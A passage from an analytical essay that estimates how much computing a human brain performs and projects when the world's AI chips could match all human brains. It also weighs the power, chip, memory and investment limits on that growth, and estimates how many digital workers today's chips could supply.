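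Carlsmith admits that he largely made up both the multiplier and the 1%. It isn't clear that the 1% means anything, and he compares it to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" The estimate also depends on the task chosen. A program that locates several objects in a picture, which people do without effort, used 300 times as many FLOP as the classifier. The estimate is only weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't far too low.

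### What the brain's energy allows

A brain runs on about 20 watts, which limits how many bits it can erase each second. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at temperature *T* releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature, this is 3 × 10^-21 joules, so 20 watts allows at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

Converting erasures into FLOP/s also requires an assumption about how many bits each FLOP erases. An ordinary 8-bit FLOP takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases at least eight bits, which limits a 20-watt machine to about 10^21 FLOP/s. Actual digital circuits erase far more. One design needs 512 erasures for an 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the limit to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

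The brain's energy budget does not strictly limit how much computing it can do. In theory, a computer can do long calculations while erasing very little information, by keeping enough to run each step backwards. If the brain worked that way, matching it could take more FLOP/s than its energy budget suggests.

The brain seems to be far less efficient than Landauer's principle allows, though. A single spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions, based his argument on ATP, the molecule that supplies the brain's energy. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules a second, and he was very confident that it needs at least ten to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. That would put the requirement below 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds such arguments about wasteful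 hardware more persuasive than those that rely on Landauer's principle alone.

### Counting communication instead of arithmetic

Processors can do little useful work if data reaches them too slowly. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore compares brains with computers by traversed edges per second (TEPS), a supercomputer benchmark. The computer builds a large random network of points and links, then searches outwards from one point until it has followed every link it can reach. Its score is the number of links it follows per second.

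A brain can't run the benchmark, so AI Impacts estimated its score by treating synapses as links and counting each spike at a synapse as one link followed. It multiplied 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second and got 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS). Sequoia, the top-scoring supercomputer in November 2014, scored 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS. By this measure, it was within the brain's estimated range, though only about a thirtieth as fast as the highest estimate.

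AI Impacts also converted its estimate into FLOP/s. The eight supercomputers it examined had a typical ratio of about 500 FLOP/s per TEPS, and at that ratio the brain would run at 0.9 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

I don't think this conversion is an independent check on estimates of the brain's computing, although AI Impacts considers TEPS a relatively independent one. The conversion starts from the same synapse and spike counts as the mechanistic method, but allows about 500 FLOP per spike instead of 1 to 100. The 500 comes from how engineers built supercomputers in 2014. Christiano got a very different answer by comparing the brain with another machine. He judged that the brain moves information no better than an Nvidia V100, an older AI chip with about 10^14 FLOP/s, which suggests that the brain has no more computing capacity than the chip.

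TEPS is more useful as a reminder that a computer with a brain's FLOP/s may lack its memory and bandwidth. Storing the strength of every synapse, at one byte each, would take 100 to 1,000 terabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a machine would need 1,250 to 12,500 of them, even if a single chip could do all the arithmetic. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the connections, so his program had to recompute them at every time step.

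Memory bandwidth is a problem too. If the machine has to fetch one byte for each spike, it fetches 10^13 to 10^15 bytes a second. An H100 reads about 3 × 10^12 bytes a second from its memory, so the fetching would occupy about 3 to 300 chips. At one FLOP per spike, the arithmetic would occupy one chip at most.

These figures apply to a machine that copies the brain's connections one by one. A program that did the same tasks differently might store much less. Running many copies of one AI model also reduces the bandwidth needed per copy, because a chip can fetch a number once and use it for several copies. Even so, dividing a machine's FLOP/s by the brain's leaves out memory and bandwidth. Carlsmith's estimates assume enough of both.

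### How confident Carlsmith is

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and puts the probability that more than 10^21 is needed below 10%. These are his personal degrees of belief, and he stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. Both estimates are consistent with, for example, a 40% chance that more than 10^15 FLOP/s is needed.

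Carlsmith's caution seems justified, given how little anyone understands about how brains process information. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when he wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and change anything. The methods revealed interesting patterns but not how the chip processes information.

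Carlsmith's choice of experts may also have lowered the estimate. He didn't try to find a representative sample, and he thinks the people he spoke to may have been unusually sympathetic to low figures.

More recent AI gives some support to the low estimates, at least for some tasks. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs less than 10^12 FLOP/s to write at the speed of speech, roughly three tokens a second. That is under a tenth of Carlsmith's lowest mechanistic estimate. But writing is only one of many things a brain does, so the whole-brain figure remains very uncertain.

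### Hardware is not ability

The main objection to predicting AI from brain estimates is that a computer with enough FLOP/s can't do anything until someone supplies the software. Moravec and Kurzweil both knew this. Moravec answered that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get better hardware, so computing power determines the rate of progress. Even if he was right about the rate, computers could have as much computing power as a brain long before they can do what a brain does.

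Much of the difficulty of modern AI lies in training. ResNet-152, an image classifier, needs about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture, but its training took about 10^19, a billion times as many. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played around 5 million games against itself during training. A company may therefore be able to afford to run a system as capable as a person long before it can afford to train one. Training also requires suitable data, which more computing doesn't automatically supply.

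Copying a brain would avoid training from scratch, but would require reading the brain's contents first. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report on mapping the connections of a mouse's 70 million neurons. The report estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that having people check the traced connections would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The whole job could take 17 years. A human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons.

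Carlsmith accepts the objection. He says he was estimating how many FLOP/s of hardware would be enough if the right software existed, and that his figures don't imply that AI as capable as a brain will arrive soon. He pointed out in 2020 that computers could already reach the values he found most plausible. The Fugaku supercomputer could do 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and a V100 GPU costing about $10,000 could do 10^14.

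That reply makes the estimate hard to test. An H100 can do 10^15 FLOP/s, yet no software running on one can do everything a person can. The hardware may be too weak, or it may be powerful enough and nobody has written the right software yet. A system that matched a person using 10^15 FLOP/s would show that this much computing is enough, whereas continued failure would only gradually make the estimate less believable.

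It makes sense to count brain-equivalents using the low end of Carlsmith's mechanistic range (10^13 FLOP/s), his central estimate (10^15 FLOP/s) and the high end of the range (10^17 FLOP/s). One H100 counts as a hundred brain-equivalents at the lowest value, one at the middle value and a hundredth of one at the highest.

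## When computing capacity would match all human brains

The world's computing capacity would match all human brains when its hardware adds up to about 8 billion brain-equivalents. The date depends on how much computing one brain does, how much capacity exists now and how fast capacity is growing. The growth rate deserves the most attention, because small changes in it move the later dates by years, and because electricity, factories and money limit how long fast growth can last.

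### The formula

If capacity multiplies by the same factor every year, then:

years to crossing = ln(people × FLOP/s per brain ÷ usable capacity) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

*People* is the number of people alive, about 8 billion. *FLOP/s per brain* is 10^13, 10^15 or 10^17, the low, middle and high values from Carlsmith's work. *Usable capacity* is the peak FLOP/s of the hardware multiplied by its utilisation. The *yearly growth factor* is 3.3 if capacity grows 3.3-fold in a year, and 1.25 if it grows 25%.

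AI chips sold by the end of 2025 have a combined capacity of 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. At the middle value of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, eight billion brains come to 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s, which is 400 times as much. If chip capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, it would match all human brains in 5.0 years (ln 400 / ln 3.3).

The dates in this section assume 100% utilisation, which no data centre achieves. This biases the comparison towards machines, because Carlsmith's brain estimates use average neuron firing rates and so already reflect normal brain activity. The dates also assume a constant population. Sharma cites a UN projection of 9.7 billion people by 2050, a rise of about 0.7% a year, which would delay a date nine years away by less than a month.

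### AI Impacts' answer for 2015

In 2015, AI Impacts estimated how many extra minds the world's hardware could run at that time, not when capacity would match all human brains. The estimates it knew of for the brain's computing power ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^18. Dividing its range for world hardware, 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, by that median gives 200 to 1,500 extra minds, or at most about one for every five million people then alive.

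Combining the highest hardware estimate with the lowest brain estimate gives the largest result, 50 million extra minds, which would have raised the world's effective population by a little under 1%. That number of minds is 250,000 times the lowest result of the median calculation. The hardware estimates account for a factor of 7.5 of this difference, and the brain estimates for a factor of 33,000.

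AI Impacts also plotted growth in the number of brain-equivalents, mostly at 25% a year, the highest rate its hardware estimates allowed for 2007 to 2015. At that rate, capacity takes more than three years to double and more than ten to grow tenfold. Using the median estimate of the brain's computing power, the formula then gives a date between 2085 and 2094 for computing capacity to match all human brains. The most favourable figures give 2038, and the largest brain estimate gives the second half of the 22nd century. AI Impacts also drew a faster projection at 86% a year, the rate Hilbert and López had found for application-specific hardware. With the median brain estimate, this makes the date more than 40 years earlier, between 2041 and 2044.

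The 25% rate was a reasonable forecast of the world's total hardware, at least for a while. It implies 1.0 to 7.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s by early 2023, and AI Impacts' later count of GPUs and TPUs, 4.0 × 10^21, falls inside that range. The projection missed the boom in AI chips, which were then a small part of the total and have since grown about fiftyfold.

The crossing date has changed mainly because computing capacity is expected to grow faster, and only slightly because the starting stock is larger. Under AI Impacts' median estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s per brain, if the stock at the end of 2025 grew by 25% a year, it would match all human brains in 2083, barely earlier than the 2015 figures imply. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, it would do so in 2040.

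### The dates from today's chips

The table starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and assumes they run at 16-bit precision and full capacity. The 3.3-fold rate is Epoch AI's average since 2022. Epoch AI also estimates that quarterly additions have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The last column uses the old 25% rate.

| FLOP/s per brain | Brain-equivalents, end of 2025 | Years to match 8 billion at 3.3× | At 2.5× | At 25% a year |
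|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2 billion | 1.2 (early 2027) | 1.5 (mid-2027) | 6.2 (2032) |
| 10^15 | 20 million | 5.0 (start of 2031) | 6.5 (mid-2032) | 27 (2052) |
| 10^17 | 200,000 | 8.9 (late 2034) | 11.6 (mid-2037) | 47 (2073) |

A tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by ln(10) ÷ ln(annual growth factor) years, which is 1.9 years at 3.3-fold growth, 2.5 years at 2.5-fold growth and 10.3 years at 25% growth. This explains why forecasts in 2015 spanned more than a century, while the dates in the fastest column of today's table span less than eight years despite a ten-thousandfold range of brain values. Today's dates are close together only because of the assumed growth, since knowledge of the brain has not improved enough since 2015 to narrow the range that much. If growth slows, the dates will spread apart again.

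The 3.3-fold rate is an estimate. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data, gives a 90% interval of six to eight months for the doubling time, which moves the middle date by about nine months either way. Growth since the end of 2025 looks closer to the 2.5-fold rate in the slower column. By the end of September 2026, the stock would have reached 49 million H100-equivalents at the 3.3-fold rate and 40 million at the 2.5-fold rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which implies about 42 million.

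Other choices in the calculation matter less than the growth rate, with one exception. At 2.5-fold growth:

- Counting only chips already running delays every date by three to seven months.
- Counting 8-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones brings the dates forward by nine months.
- Adding the GPUs that AI Impacts counted in early 2023, most of them in consumer devices, brings the dates forward by two or three months.
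- Utilisation of 5% to 30%, the range Epoch AI assumes for chips answering users, delays the dates by 1.3 to 3.3 years.

The 2.5-fold column shows when chips could, in principle, do as much arithmetic as all human brains. They would actually do that much a couple of years later.

### Electricity

An H100-equivalent currently needs about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the data centre's other power use. Epoch AI estimated that the chips in its first count, equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, would alone draw over 10 gigawatts, and a data centre typically draws about twice as much power as its chips. The figure is higher, at 1.6 kilowatts, for the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, which has about 1.1 gigawatts for 700,000 H100-equivalents. It is lower, at 1.1 kilowatts, based on the power OpenAI has disclosed.

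At 1.3 kilowatts each, the 20 million chips would draw 26 gigawatts. According to Shiller, the world generates about 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 3,400 gigawatts, so the chips would use less than 1% of it. The world's 8 billion human brains, at 20 watts each, use 160 gigawatts.

Shiller estimates that chips' energy efficiency improves by around 40% a year. If computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, the electricity it needs therefore grows about 2.4-fold a year. The next table applies these rates up to each crossing date and includes yearly investment in AI, based on assumptions explained later.

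| FLOP/s per brain | H100-equivalents needed | Date at 3.3× growth | Power needed | Share of present world electricity | Yearly AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 80 million | Early 2027 | 70 GW | 2% | $1 trillion (2026) |
| 10^15 | 8 billion | Start of 2031 | 1,900 GW | 56% | $42 trillion (2030) |
| 10^17 | 800 billion | Late 2034 | 52,000 GW | 15 times all of it | $1,700 trillion (2034) |

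The lowest estimate of the computing capacity needed to match all human brains is 8 × 10^22 FLOP/s, and the electricity to run it looks affordable. Shiller independently calculates that 1% of the world's electricity could run slightly more than that, about 10^23 FLOP/s, on current chips, though he leaves out cooling and other overheads. He puts the cost of this electricity at less than $100 billion a year. AI companies could afford that, although getting the power to the right places could take time.

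The International Energy Agency, in a projection that Sharma cites, expects all the world's data centres to use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. Matching human brains at the start of 2031, the middle crossing, would take almost eighteen times as much power. The projection may well be too low, because the AI chips sold by September 2026 could already draw about 40 gigawatts at full power on the assumptions above. But supplying eighteen times the projected power within four years would require power stations that nobody has begun to build.

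One trend does point to faster growth in power. *AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, reports that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is 2.3-fold growth a year, nearly as fast as the middle crossing requires. But a developer can choose a site where power is available, which isn't possible for the world as a whole. Reaching 1,900 gigawatts would take about 1,700 sites as large as New Carlisle.

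### Sharma's energy ceiling

Sharma sets aside how fast anyone can build power stations and asks how much computing the world's energy could support if people chose to spend it that way. His formula is:

computing capacity = total power × share spent on computing × operations per joule

The world used energy at an average rate of about 2 × 10^13 watts in 2024. Sharma assumes that computers perform 10^12 FLOP per joule, about a tenth or less of the best figures that chip makers advertise, to allow for cooling, moving data and idle circuits. (The 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent used above implies a similar figure, 0.8 × 10^12.) If all of this energy went to computing, it would support at most 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s. Sharma divides this by his central estimate of 10^16 FLOP/s per brain and gets 2 billion brain-equivalents, a quarter of the human population.

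This ceiling is higher than today's power grid would allow because it counts primary energy, including the petrol in cars, the gas in boilers and the heat lost at power stations. At the same efficiency, the world's electricity alone would support about 340 million brain-equivalents. For more realistic shares of primary energy, Sharma estimates 20 million at 1% and 200 million at 10%. All data centres together used 0.24% of primary energy in 2024.

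The result again depends on how much computing power is assumed to equal one brain. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, all the world's energy would support 20 billion brain-equivalents, and at 10^17 only 200 million. Sharma concludes that the binding limit is allocation rather than physical capacity, but his central estimate supports this only weakly. Even if computing used all the world's energy, leaving none for food, heating or transport, present-day hardware would provide less than one brain-equivalent per person, so his conclusion depends on chips improving.

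His scenarios for 2035 differ mainly in how much efficiency improves. They estimate the share of today's energy needed to give each of 10 billion people one brain-equivalent. The share is half if efficiency improves tenfold, 5% if it improves a hundredfold, and less than 1% if it improves a thousandfold. At the 40% a year that Shiller reports, efficiency would multiply by about 20 over nine years, and the share would be about a quarter.

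Chip sales provide another check on Sharma's method. He assumes that AI did 5% to 30% of data-centre computing in 2024 and estimates AI computing capacity at 1.8 × 10^21 to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, which implies 6.7 × 10^21 FLOP/s a year earlier, near the middle of his range. Sharma's estimate comes from electricity bills and Epoch AI's from chip makers' accounts, so their agreement is some reason to trust both to within a factor of a few.

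### Chips and memory

Manufacturers added about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, which tripled the stock. To reach 8 billion by the start of 2031 at 3.3-fold annual growth, they would have to add 5.6 billion in the last year alone, about 420 times as many as in 2025. Faster chips would supply part of the increase. GPU speed has doubled about every two and a half years, or quadrupled in five. If that continues, factories would still have to make about 100 times as many chips a year as in 2025. At 2.5-fold annual growth, the stock would reach 8 billion in mid-2032, and factories would have to make about 60 times as many chips a year as in 2025.

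Chip output can rise fast for a short time. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. Each chip was also more powerful, so the computing capacity it shipped doubled. A supplier can do that by moving existing production lines to a new product, but a hundredfold increase needs new factories and specialised machines to fill them.

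Memory could become a tighter limit than processing power. It accounted for nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If memory prices stayed the same, even free processors would cut component costs by only about a third. Extrapolating FLOP/s assumes that memory production keeps up.

Memory would also change the crossing date for machines that copy a brain's connections. Each copy needs the memory of at least 1,250 H100s, so eight billion copies would need the memory of 10^13 H100s. That is half a million times the memory of the stock at the end of 2025, assuming every H100-equivalent has an H100's memory. If total memory grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach the required level in 2040, thirteen years after FLOP/s became sufficient under the lowest estimate for the brain.

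In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and that the price of renting a GPU for an hour had risen about 30% that year. The higher price is evidence of a current shortage, but it also encourages manufacturers to expand, which is a reason to expect more chips later.

### Money

If a dollar keeps buying about 30% more computing power each year, capacity can grow 3.3-fold a year only if spending grows about 2.5-fold a year (3.3 ÷ 1.3). The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending much more slowly, by 70% a year, or 1.7-fold.

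If total AI investment grew 2.5-fold a year from about $1 trillion in 2026, it would reach $2.5 trillion in 2027, $6 trillion in 2028, $16 trillion in 2029 and $42 trillion in 2030. The 2030 figure is about two-fifths of present world output. Investment over the five years would total $68 trillion. The cost of New Carlisle provides a rough check on this total. It was $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. If that price fell in line with the 30% trend, 8 billion H100-equivalents would cost a little over $100 trillion at the start of 2031. Both totals are so large that the difference between them hardly matters.

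The cloud companies leading the construction already spend most of their operating profits on capital investment, so they will increasingly need outside money. AI companies' revenue growth is the best reason to expect that they will get it. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Investors might well fund several more years of rapid expansion on results like that, but no company can triple its revenue every quarter for long.

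Epoch AI thinks the leading developers, which have been expanding faster than the industry as a whole, can keep doing so for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's chips. After that, they could sustain fourfold growth only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. The same is true of 3.3-fold growth in the world's stock. A forecaster who extends that trend into the 2030s is therefore assuming an economic transformation, and can't use the resulting number of brain-equivalents as evidence that one is coming.

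### How long the growth can last

Predicting when computing capacity will pass the lowest threshold, 10^13 FLOP/s per brain, requires little extrapolation, because AI companies had already bought about half of the required 80 million H100-equivalents by September 2026. Even if yearly investment stayed at $1 trillion, the stock would pass 80 million in the second half of 2027, assuming that additions in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025. Only a sudden collapse in sales would delay this by much.

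At 10^15, capacity would have to keep growing 3.3-fold a year for five years, which seems very unlikely. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, is among the more confident assessments of how far current trends can go. It finds no compelling reason for them to stop before 2030, and names investors losing confidence, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of an earlier slowdown. But it projects that installed capacity will grow 2.3-fold a year, while AI's energy use grows only 1.6-fold a year and reaches 1.2% of the world's electricity. If capacity grew 2.3-fold a year from the end of 2025, the 10^15 crossing would come in early 2033, beyond the period the report covers.

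Assuming a limit on investment gives a more believable date. Suppose investment grows 70% a year until 2029, when it reaches about $5 trillion, and then stays there. Capacity keeps growing because a dollar buys 30% more computing each year. It reaches 8 billion H100-equivalents in 2036, or in early 2037 if chips last only six years. If investment instead stays at $1 trillion from 2026 onwards, capacity reaches that level in about 2042.

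If efficiency kept improving 40% a year, waiting would also cut the electricity needed for the same capacity from 1,900 gigawatts at the start of 2031 to about 300 gigawatts in 2036, which is 9% of present world electricity. The middle crossing therefore requires an economic transformation only if it is to happen by about 2031.

For the highest estimate for the brain, 10^17, the extrapolation fails. By 2034 it would require a single year's investment of about sixteen times present world output, and more than twice the energy the world now uses in all forms. With investment capped at $5 trillion, computing capacity would match all human brains in the early 2050s, provided chips kept getting 30% cheaper per operation for another 25 years. It is hard to have much confidence in either the continued price decline or the date.

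| FLOP/s per brain | 3.3× growth continues | Investment levels off at $5 trillion | Investment stays at $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Early 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |
| 10^15 | Start of 2031 | About 2036 | About 2042 |
| 10^17 | Late 2034 | Early 2050s | About 2060 |

The lowest and highest estimates of the brain's computing capacity give dates less than eight years apart at constant 3.3-fold growth, but about 25 years apart if investment levels off at $5 trillion. Uncertainty about the brain, which has little effect on the date under fast growth, is then once more the largest uncertainty in the forecast.

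### Shiller's estimate of digital minds

Shiller also divides future computing capacity by an amount per mind, but he does so to estimate how many AI systems might deserve moral consideration. He counts as a "digital mind" any system that shows enough of certain observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. He leaves open whether such a system is conscious.

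He projects the world's AI computing capacity to 2050, guesses what share of it will run digital minds, and divides that capacity by the FLOP/s one mind needs. The projections start from 2025 production of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, which matches the 13 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's data. In his moderate scenario, spending on chips rises tenfold by 2032, to about $1 trillion a year, and world capacity reaches 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP/s in 2035. This is just short of the 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s needed for the middle crossing, and the date is close to the 2036 estimate from the budget limit. In his two conservative scenarios, capacity never reaches that level. The moderate scenario may already be too slow, since AI investment (including buildings and power equipment) is near $1 trillion in 2026.

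Shiller considers shares of computing capacity from 0.001% to 10%, and thinks 0.001% to 0.1% the most plausible. He tries several values for the FLOP/s of one mind, including Carlsmith's 10^15 for a human brain and 1.4 × 10^12 for a small language model, Llama-2 7B, processing 100 tokens a second. With the moderate scenario, a 0.01% share and the small model's FLOP/s, the hardware could run 44 million digital minds in 2030 and about 530 million in 2035. With the human brain's FLOP/s, it could run about 62,000 and 745,000, roughly 700 times fewer. Shiller describes each input as highly speculative.

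He also estimates the number of digital minds from demand, by asking how many virtual friends, tutors, assistants and so on people will want. His median estimate is about 5 million in 2030 and 250 million in 2035, fewer than the hardware could run in his moderate scenario with the small model. He concludes that computing capacity probably won't limit the number of digital minds.

None of these figures measures labour. Shiller expects the most numerous digital minds to be companions and other consumer products, and he assumes that a virtual friend is active for about six hours a week. A system that designed drugs around the clock, with no lasting goals or personality, might do the work of a large laboratory but add almost nothing to his count.

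## How many human workers today's AI chips could stand in for

An estimate of the labour AI chips could supply doesn't need a figure for the brain. It can start from the tokens AI systems produce and divide by the number they need to do one person's daily work:

digital workers = tokens produced per day ÷ tokens per working day

In the Epoch AI essay *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) applied this method to OpenAI's chips. Their median estimate was 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

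### From OpenAI's chips to tokens

Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in autumn 2025 and used 480,000 of them for inference. At 8-bit precision and full speed, the inference chips could do 8 × 10^25 FLOP a day. Epoch AI put the useful amount at around 10^25, about an eighth of the peak and within the 5% to 30% utilisation it assumes.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so it probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. A budget of 10^25 FLOP a day is therefore enough for 17 to 100 trillion tokens.

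Epoch AI also estimated daily tokens from ChatGPT usage. Users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, which would have reached 4 billion by September at the growth rate of the time. At an assumed 4,000 tokens per message, that comes to 16 trillion tokens a day. Businesses that connect their own programs to the model are assumed to add 25% more, for a total of 20 trillion. Blending the two calculations gives a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

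As a check, Epoch AI cites the 980 trillion tokens that Google's models processed in July 2025, which is over 30 trillion a day. But this total may include text the models read as well as text they wrote, which weakens the check. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI thinks a later Google figure very likely includes both. If the 2025 figure does too, Google's models may have written only a few trillion tokens a day.

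### From tokens to workers

People think at about 380 words a minute, according to Epoch AI. Over an eight-hour day, that is 182,000 words, or about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens a day by 240,000 gives about 80 million digital workers.

That calculation treats a GPT-5 token as worth the same as a token of human thought. Epoch AI's other conversion avoids this by using results from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR gives models software tasks and records how long people take on the same tasks. For a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens.

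| Conversion | Tokens per working day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million |
| METR's tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR's tasks, high token use | 8 million | 2.4 million |

The conversion from METR's tasks seems better because it compares the work that AI and humans finish, but it is limited to software. Epoch AI combined both conversions because the right exchange rate varies so much between jobs. The combined median of 7 million is close to the middle of the range from METR's tasks, so including the conversion from thinking speed seems to have raised the top of the interval more than it moved the median.

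Seven million workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer but less than 1% of the people paid for mental work.

### The same chips measured in brains

For OpenAI's inference chips, 10^25 FLOP per day works out to 1.16 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, that is equivalent to about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000.

Epoch AI calls this around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but the ratio between its figures is only 60 (7 million to 116,000), or 70 if the smaller figure is rounded to 100,000. A ratio of 500 would require an estimate of 50 million or more. The abstract of Denain and colleagues' essay mentions "tens of millions of digital workers", so the 500 may be left over from an earlier, higher estimate.

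Part of the remaining gap comes from working hours. A brain-equivalent runs all day, while Epoch AI's digital worker works eight hours a day. In eight-hour shifts, the same chips could supply about 350,000 brain-equivalents, which narrows the gap with 7 million to a factor of 20.

The rest comes from how much computing each method assigns to a person. If 7 million workers share 10^25 FLOP over eight-hour days, each gets about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s while working, a twentieth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. A worker should need less than a brain, because a brain also sees, moves a body and keeps it upright, and a model uses no tokens for these when it debugs a program. The worker estimate also covers only tasks that models can do, and many of these may take them little computing.

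The two methods are compatible, because 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s is within Carlsmith's range. At his lowest mechanistic value, 10^13 FLOP/s, the brain method gives 35 million eight-hour workers, five times Epoch AI's median. The token method is the better guide to labour available now, because it is based on existing software.

### Agents on the chips shipped through 2027

A year after the OpenAI estimate, Epoch AI published one for the whole industry. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) start with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 through 2027, because they consider this fast memory the bottleneck in making AI chips. They calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 manufacturers could build with it, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model such as the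 one behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

| Model | Agents running at once | Full-time workers with the same weekly hours |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable models | 33–171 million | 140–700 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

The range of 33 to 171 million comes from the summary of the full report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. The figures in the last column are about 4.2 times those in the column before it because the agents run day and night.

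By these figures, agents using the best models could work more hours than the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States, but fewer than the world's 1 billion. The only date given, the end of 2027, is for memory shipments. Li and Bye warn that data-centre construction could delay the chips' use.

The 7 million figure from 2025 covers one company's inference chips and measures work done, while the 140 to 700 million figure covers nearly all recent AI chips and counts hours, so the newer figure isn't an update of the older one. In one of those hours, an agent may finish a week's programming or produce nothing usable.

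The choice of model matters more than the number of chips. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, a GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once in a recent benchmark. The benchmark replays recorded programming sessions and, according to Nvidia, requires the system to maintain a set speed for every agent. If Li and Bye used this result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, their 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300s. With the best models, each of those chips would run only one to five agents.

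In their totals, Li and Bye also assume that all the chips are running agents. In a separate revenue calculation, they assume that paying customers use only 20% of the computing. At that share, the best models would work as many hours as about 30 to 140 million full-time workers.

Li and Bye calculate that even this much would require customers to spend $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. If AI developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless prices fall, many of the agents would have no paying customer. Prices may well fall before then, since Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 47% a quarter since 2023.

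### Estimates from chip-hours and copies

Milkweed uses prices to estimate how many workers AI chips could replace. In METR's tests, about $80 spent on AI models replaced 13 hours of human labour, or roughly $6 an hour. Milkweed assumes this is half the hourly cost of renting an H100, so half an hour on the chip replaces an hour of expert work. By Milkweed's count, the world had about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, enough to replace 8 million people at any one time, or just under 1% of the people paid for mental work.

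The estimate is sensitive to the rental price. If an H100 cost $3 an hour instead of about $12, the same $6 would buy two hours on the chip, and the estimate would fall to 2 million. But the price of a token includes the AI company's profit, so a task that costs $6 uses less than $6 of chip time, which partly offsets the fall.

Milkweed projected that the cost of running AI would keep falling at least tenfold a year, which would raise the share of knowledge work that chips could do to 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027. Its evidence was that the price of GPT-4-quality text had fallen from $40 to $0.10 per million tokens in under two years. But employers may prefer a better model at the old price to an old model at a lower price. The number of AI workers would then grow more slowly, though each could do more.

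01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a blog post from March 2026, estimates that the world's AI chips could support 6.8 million digital employees. It assumes that each one writes 100 tokens a second and that a machine with eight chips can serve fifteen of them. It counts only 6 million chips, each comparable to an H100 in peak speed, although companies had bought about 20 million by the end of 2025. It also assumes that each digital employee works a 40-hour week and that the chips sit idle for the other 128 hours. Running the chips all week would raise the estimate to 28 million, even without correcting the number of chips.

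The post predicts that computing capacity will match that of the world's knowledge workers in 2030, assuming that models become fourteen times as efficient and the stock reaches 60 million chips. The chip figure looks too low, since sales had already passed 40 million H100-equivalents by September 2026. The efficiency gain is much harder to check.

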